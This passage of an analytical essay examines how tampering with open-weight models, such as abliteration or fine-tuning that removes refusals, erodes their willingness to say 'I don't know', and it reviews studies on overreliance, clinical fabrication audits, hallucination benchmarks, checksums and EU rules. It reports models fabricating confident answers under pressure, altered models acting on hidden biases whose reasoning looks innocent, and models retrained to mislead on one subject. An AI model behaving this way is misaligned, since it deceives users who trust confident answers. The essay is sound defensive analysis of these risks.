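Now suppose someone removes its abstention, and it guesses wrongly on all 200 questions it used to decline:

$$\frac{100+200}{1000}=30\%$$

The number of false answers has tripled. Even if one guess in ten happened to be right, 28% of the answers would be false.

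A model can also stop abstaining but still warn the user that it is guessing:

| Version of the model | Answers given | False answers | False answers with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses, and marks the guesses as doubtful | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Guesses, with no warning | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

The last two versions have the same error and abstention rates. How much worse the last one is depends on whether users pay attention to warnings.

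### How widely altered models spread

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The downloads are unevenly spread, since the tenth most popular model alone had about 2.6 million. They also don't measure the number of users, because one automated system can download the same model many times.

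Some of these models end up inside other products. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. A language model classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, though nobody checked its labels by hand. But 37% of the applications were general-purpose chatbots and 16% processed documents. Another 110 mentioned Telegram, where people may never learn which model is behind the bot they are talking to. Someone who uses such a program to summarise a contract has no use for a model with its refusals removed, and would be harmed if it invented clauses.

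These figures measure how far uncensored models have spread, but they are a poor estimate of how many models have lost their honesty. In Kabir and Tiganj's tests, abliteration increased fabrication in Qwen but not in Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning can eliminate abstention, and nobody labels the resulting models as uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched more than 700,000 language models, so the uncensored ones were under 2% of the total, but it is unknown how many of the others had stopped saying "I don't know".

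### How far people rely on confident wording

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". The participants chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on answers with strongly confident openings 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

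People relied even more on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is...". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also notes that people read a plain statement as a confident one. Tampering therefore only has to remove "I think" to put a model's guesses in the form that people trust most.

Rathi and colleagues then estimated how often this would mislead people. On multiple-choice exam questions in English, 38.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's strongly worded answers were wrong. People relied on 66.3% of strongly worded English answers. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated 25.2% chance that a user relies on such an answer and is misled. For GPT-4o, the figure was 7.5%. These are rough estimates because the error rates and the reliance rates come from different questions. Participants also saw only the opening of each answer, so they couldn't reject one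 for looking implausible.

Hedges can protect people, but only if they appear on the wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) had 210 people watch recordings of an AI choosing puzzle pieces from somebody's instructions and judge whether it had picked the right ones. When participants saw only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the messages also included a precise description of each piece, and an expression of doubt wherever the choice was wrong, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

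No real model hedges that accurately. When the researchers placed the doubts according to the AI's own uncertainty, which identified mistakes barely better than chance, participants heeded the doubts but did not make better decisions. Removing a model's hedges therefore does little harm if they were badly placed.

Applying these acceptance rates to the 1,000 questions gives a sense of scale, although a puzzle is very different from a factual question. The user would accept 78 false answers from the original model. If the altered model marked its 200 extra guesses as doubtful, the user would accept 150 false answers. Without those warnings, the user would accept 234.

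### When the AI always has an answer

A model that never abstains may also make its users less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let participants decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI they used nearly always got wrong.

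| Measure | No AI | AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, when people could request prepared wrong advice | 44% | 3% |
| Declined to answer, when the advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which people could request advice and no money was at stake. Adding a financial incentive helped a little in another experiment, where some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. With access to the AI, they asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for people without the incentive, and declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2%. People with the same incentive but no AI declined 41% of the time.

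These experiments compare bad advice with no advice. To estimate the harm from tampering, researchers would also need a group whose AI answers "I don't know" to the same questions. People in that group might decline to answer more often, or they might guess anyway. Adding the group would be simple, and it would show how much a model's abstention leads its users to abstain.

### Errors in law and medicine

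Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. These cases show that trained professionals sometimes act on fabrications they could have checked, but not whether any of the lawyers used an altered model. The tracker's figure is a count rather than an error rate, and part of the increase may come from better detection.

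The most useful evidence for medicine comes from *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, an audit by De and Pavuluri (August 2026). They used recordings of 51 people who read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", with one hand in cold or warm water. They asked seven language models to rate each speaker's pain from 1 to 10 using only a transcript.

De and Pavuluri tested whether the transcripts contain information about pain and found none. A simple classifier detected pain from the sound of the voices with an AUROC of 0.622, but from the words it scored 0.489, about the same as guessing. Abstaining was therefore the right response, and any confident pain score was a fabrication.

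When the prompt said that abstaining was acceptable, six of the models abstained on at least 99% of the transcripts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 91%. Without that permission, Llama abstained on 58%. De and Pavuluri then wrote prompts that pressured the models to answer. In one kind, a doctor urgently needed a number and would not accept a refusal. In another, the user suggested that the pain was about 8 and asked for the model's opinion. They wrote three versions of each, and counted an answer as confident fabrication if the model gave a score with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

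| Model | Abstained, urgent doctor | Confident fabrication, urgent doctor | Average confidence when it answered | Confident fabrication, user suggests 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 0% | 0.17 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0% | 0.17 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 0% | 0.16 | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 15% | 0.63 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 1% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 53% | 0.77 | 10% |
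| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 76% | 0.76 | 99% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini abstained about equally often under the doctor's pressure, but GPT-5.2 almost always gave a confidence figure that marked its answer as a guess, so anyone who read the figure would know to ignore the answer. Other answers came with no such warning. For example, the transcript "10 inches" got a pain score of 10 with complete confidence, apparently because it contained that number.

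De and Pavuluri conclude that confident fabrication is specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. That conclusion seems too simple given the last column, where GPT-4o mini fabricated confidently in 42% of trials when the user suggested a number, and Gemini did so in only 10%. Abstention also depended heavily on the wording of the request. GPT-5.2's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100% across three versions of the doctor's request.

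The audit tested models that nobody had tampered with, so it does not directly measure the effects of tampering. The two open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek-V3, were near opposite ends of the table. The audit's design would suit a test of altered copies, because fine-tuning a model cannot make these transcripts informative and abstaining would remain the right response. The audit measured only the models' answers, and no patient received treatment based on a made-up score.

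### How often unaltered models guess

The harm from tampering is the difference between the altered model and what people would otherwise have used. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how often models guess at factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

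The original model in the 1,000-question example has a rate of 33%, because it guessed at 100 of the 300 questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, the firm put the rate for OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The lowest rates on the current test are about 4%, for two Gemini 4 models, and 8%, for the small LFM3-1.7B.

Rates for open-weight models also vary widely. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis' figures of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release the weights, up from 39% for its predecessor, K2.6. The firm changed the questions in October, so these figures are not directly comparable with the newer ones. By then, newer versions of the DeepSeek and GLM models led the firm's general ranking of open-weight models.

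A model that guesses more often can still give fewer false answers if it answers more questions correctly. Kimi K3 guessed more often than K2.6 when it couldn't answer correctly, but it got 46% of the questions right, compared with 33% for K2.6. Ignoring partial answers, about 37% of K3's answers were false, compared with 44% of K2.6's.

The rate does show how much further tampering could reduce a model's caution. The table applies several of these rates to a model that knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. In each case, tampering makes the model guess wrongly on every question it used to decline, so 30% of its answers are false.

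| Guessing rate before tampering | Comparable model | Answers that were false before | False answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.7% | 18 |
| 59% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 20.2% | 123 |
| 51% | Kimi K3 | 17.9% | 147 |
| 28% | GLM-5.2 | 10.7% | 216 |
| 4% | Gemini 4 Argon | 1.7% | 288 |

Tampering would hardly change a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it would severely damage one as cautious as Gemini 4 Argon. If open-weight developers make their models more honest, tampering will therefore do more damage than it does now.

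### Why the added harm may be small

People can already download an unaltered model that almost never abstains. If someone removed GLM-5.2's abstention, it would guess about as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, which people used despite its guessing.

A guess can also be useful. Suppose a user looks up the answer whenever the model abstains or makes a guess they don't trust. Removing abstention then saves them a search each time they trust a guess. Even if every guess is wrong, removing abstention hurts the user only when believing a false answer is worse than having to look up the true one. That is clearly the case for a drug dose but may not be for a pub quiz, and a user who knows that the model guesses can look up the answers that matter.

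Users may also learn to distrust an unreliable model. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's acceptance of a model's answers depended more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. Someone who catches a model inventing facts a few times will probably rely on it less.

All these arguments assume that users know what kind of model they have. The published guessing rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives people reason to be wary of that model, but someone with an altered copy of GLM-5.2 who looks up the original's published rate will find 28% and trust the copy more than they should. Learning from experience also requires noticing the errors, and people tend to ask a model about things they can't easily check.

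Selective changes are even harder to notice. Suppose the model used to decline 200 questions, and tampering makes it answer only the 20 about drug doses. The share of its answers that are false rises from 12.5% to 14.6%, which a general test could easily miss. But the model now invents a dose every time it should have said that it didn't know. Models retrained to mislead on a single subject are dangerous because their accuracy on everything else gives users a reason to believe them.

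Such a change can be unintentional. The abliterated models in Fafuła's simulated investment fund bet on rising prices more often, although nobody had asked them to, and someone who read only their reasoning would have had little cause for suspicion. The added harm is probably small for people who alter a model themselves, know what they have done and ask it unimportant questions. It could be much larger for people who use the altered model through someone else's product.

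### Checking where a model came from

A user can detect some hidden changes with a checksum, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the code. If a downloaded file matches the developer's published checksum, nobody has altered the file. The checksum has to come from the developer, because anyone who uploads an altered copy can publish a matching checksum for it.

Comparing checksums works only for exact copies. Many people run compressed versions, which never match the original even if the person who made them was careful and honest. Users could instead download the official weights and compress them themselves, or get a compressed version from the developer. The checksum should also cover the chat template, since an outdated template changed the prompts in one of Fafuła's experiments.

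A matching checksum shows that the model is the original but doesn't show whether it is honest. It also can't help a company that fine-tunes a model itself, because the company intends the weights to change.

### Testing after every change

That company can test abstention before and after each round of fine-tuning, using the same answerable and unanswerable questions. With 200 unanswerable questions, the margin of error on an abstention rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the collapses that Shen and colleagues found after full fine-tuning, but not a small decline.

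The clinical audit suggests three additions to a simple test. GPT-5.2's abstention rate under pressure ranged from 18% to 100% depending on the wording, so the test needs several wordings. It should also record the model's stated confidence, to distinguish a guess flagged as uncertain from a confident fabrication. And it should include prompts that don't explicitly permit abstention, because many users won't think to give that permission.

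Measuring calibration adds little work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it requires only a confidence score and a judgement of whether each answer is right, and most benchmarks already provide both. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the research. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model would then have a baseline to compare against.

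General questions may miss damage to one subject, so a hospital should also write its own questions about drugs, doses and local rules. If the model abstains less after fine-tuning, the hospital can try a repair like the one Shi and colleagues designed, since it still has the weights from before fine-tuning.

### Checking the answers

Some fabrications are easy to catch without examining the model. A program can search a court database for every case an AI legal assistant cites, or compare a suggested dose with a published range. These checks work even if someone has tampered with the weights, provided the program runs outside the model and somebody maintains it. Searching a court database will show that a case doesn't exist, but not that the model has misdescribed a real one.

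Showing users the sources is less reliable. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, but citations also increased their trust when the sources only weakly supported the answers. It adds that making people stop and think before accepting an answer can reduce overreliance, though this takes them more effort. A fabricating model can invent citations as easily as facts, so links help only if users open them.

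### What EU rules require of people who modify models

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how a model works. Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

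Hardly any of the tampering in the research on honesty would come close to meeting this test. Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 554 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on 728 million, or 0.13% as many. Abliteration requires even less computation. A person who removes a model's refusals, damages its ability to abstain from answering and posts the result online would therefore usually take on none of a provider's duties.

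The original developer has more responsibilities, but they mostly end at release. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. The documentation could include an abstention baseline and a warning that fine-tuning tends to erode it. Licences can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider them hard to enforce.

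The Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, including some medical ones, although the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these rules. Under them, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or adapts a general one for a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider and has to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. This puts the duty on the company best placed to test the model in actual use. But a model can become more accurate by guessing at questions it used to decline, so an accuracy requirement protects patients from fabrication only if the company also counts wrong answers.
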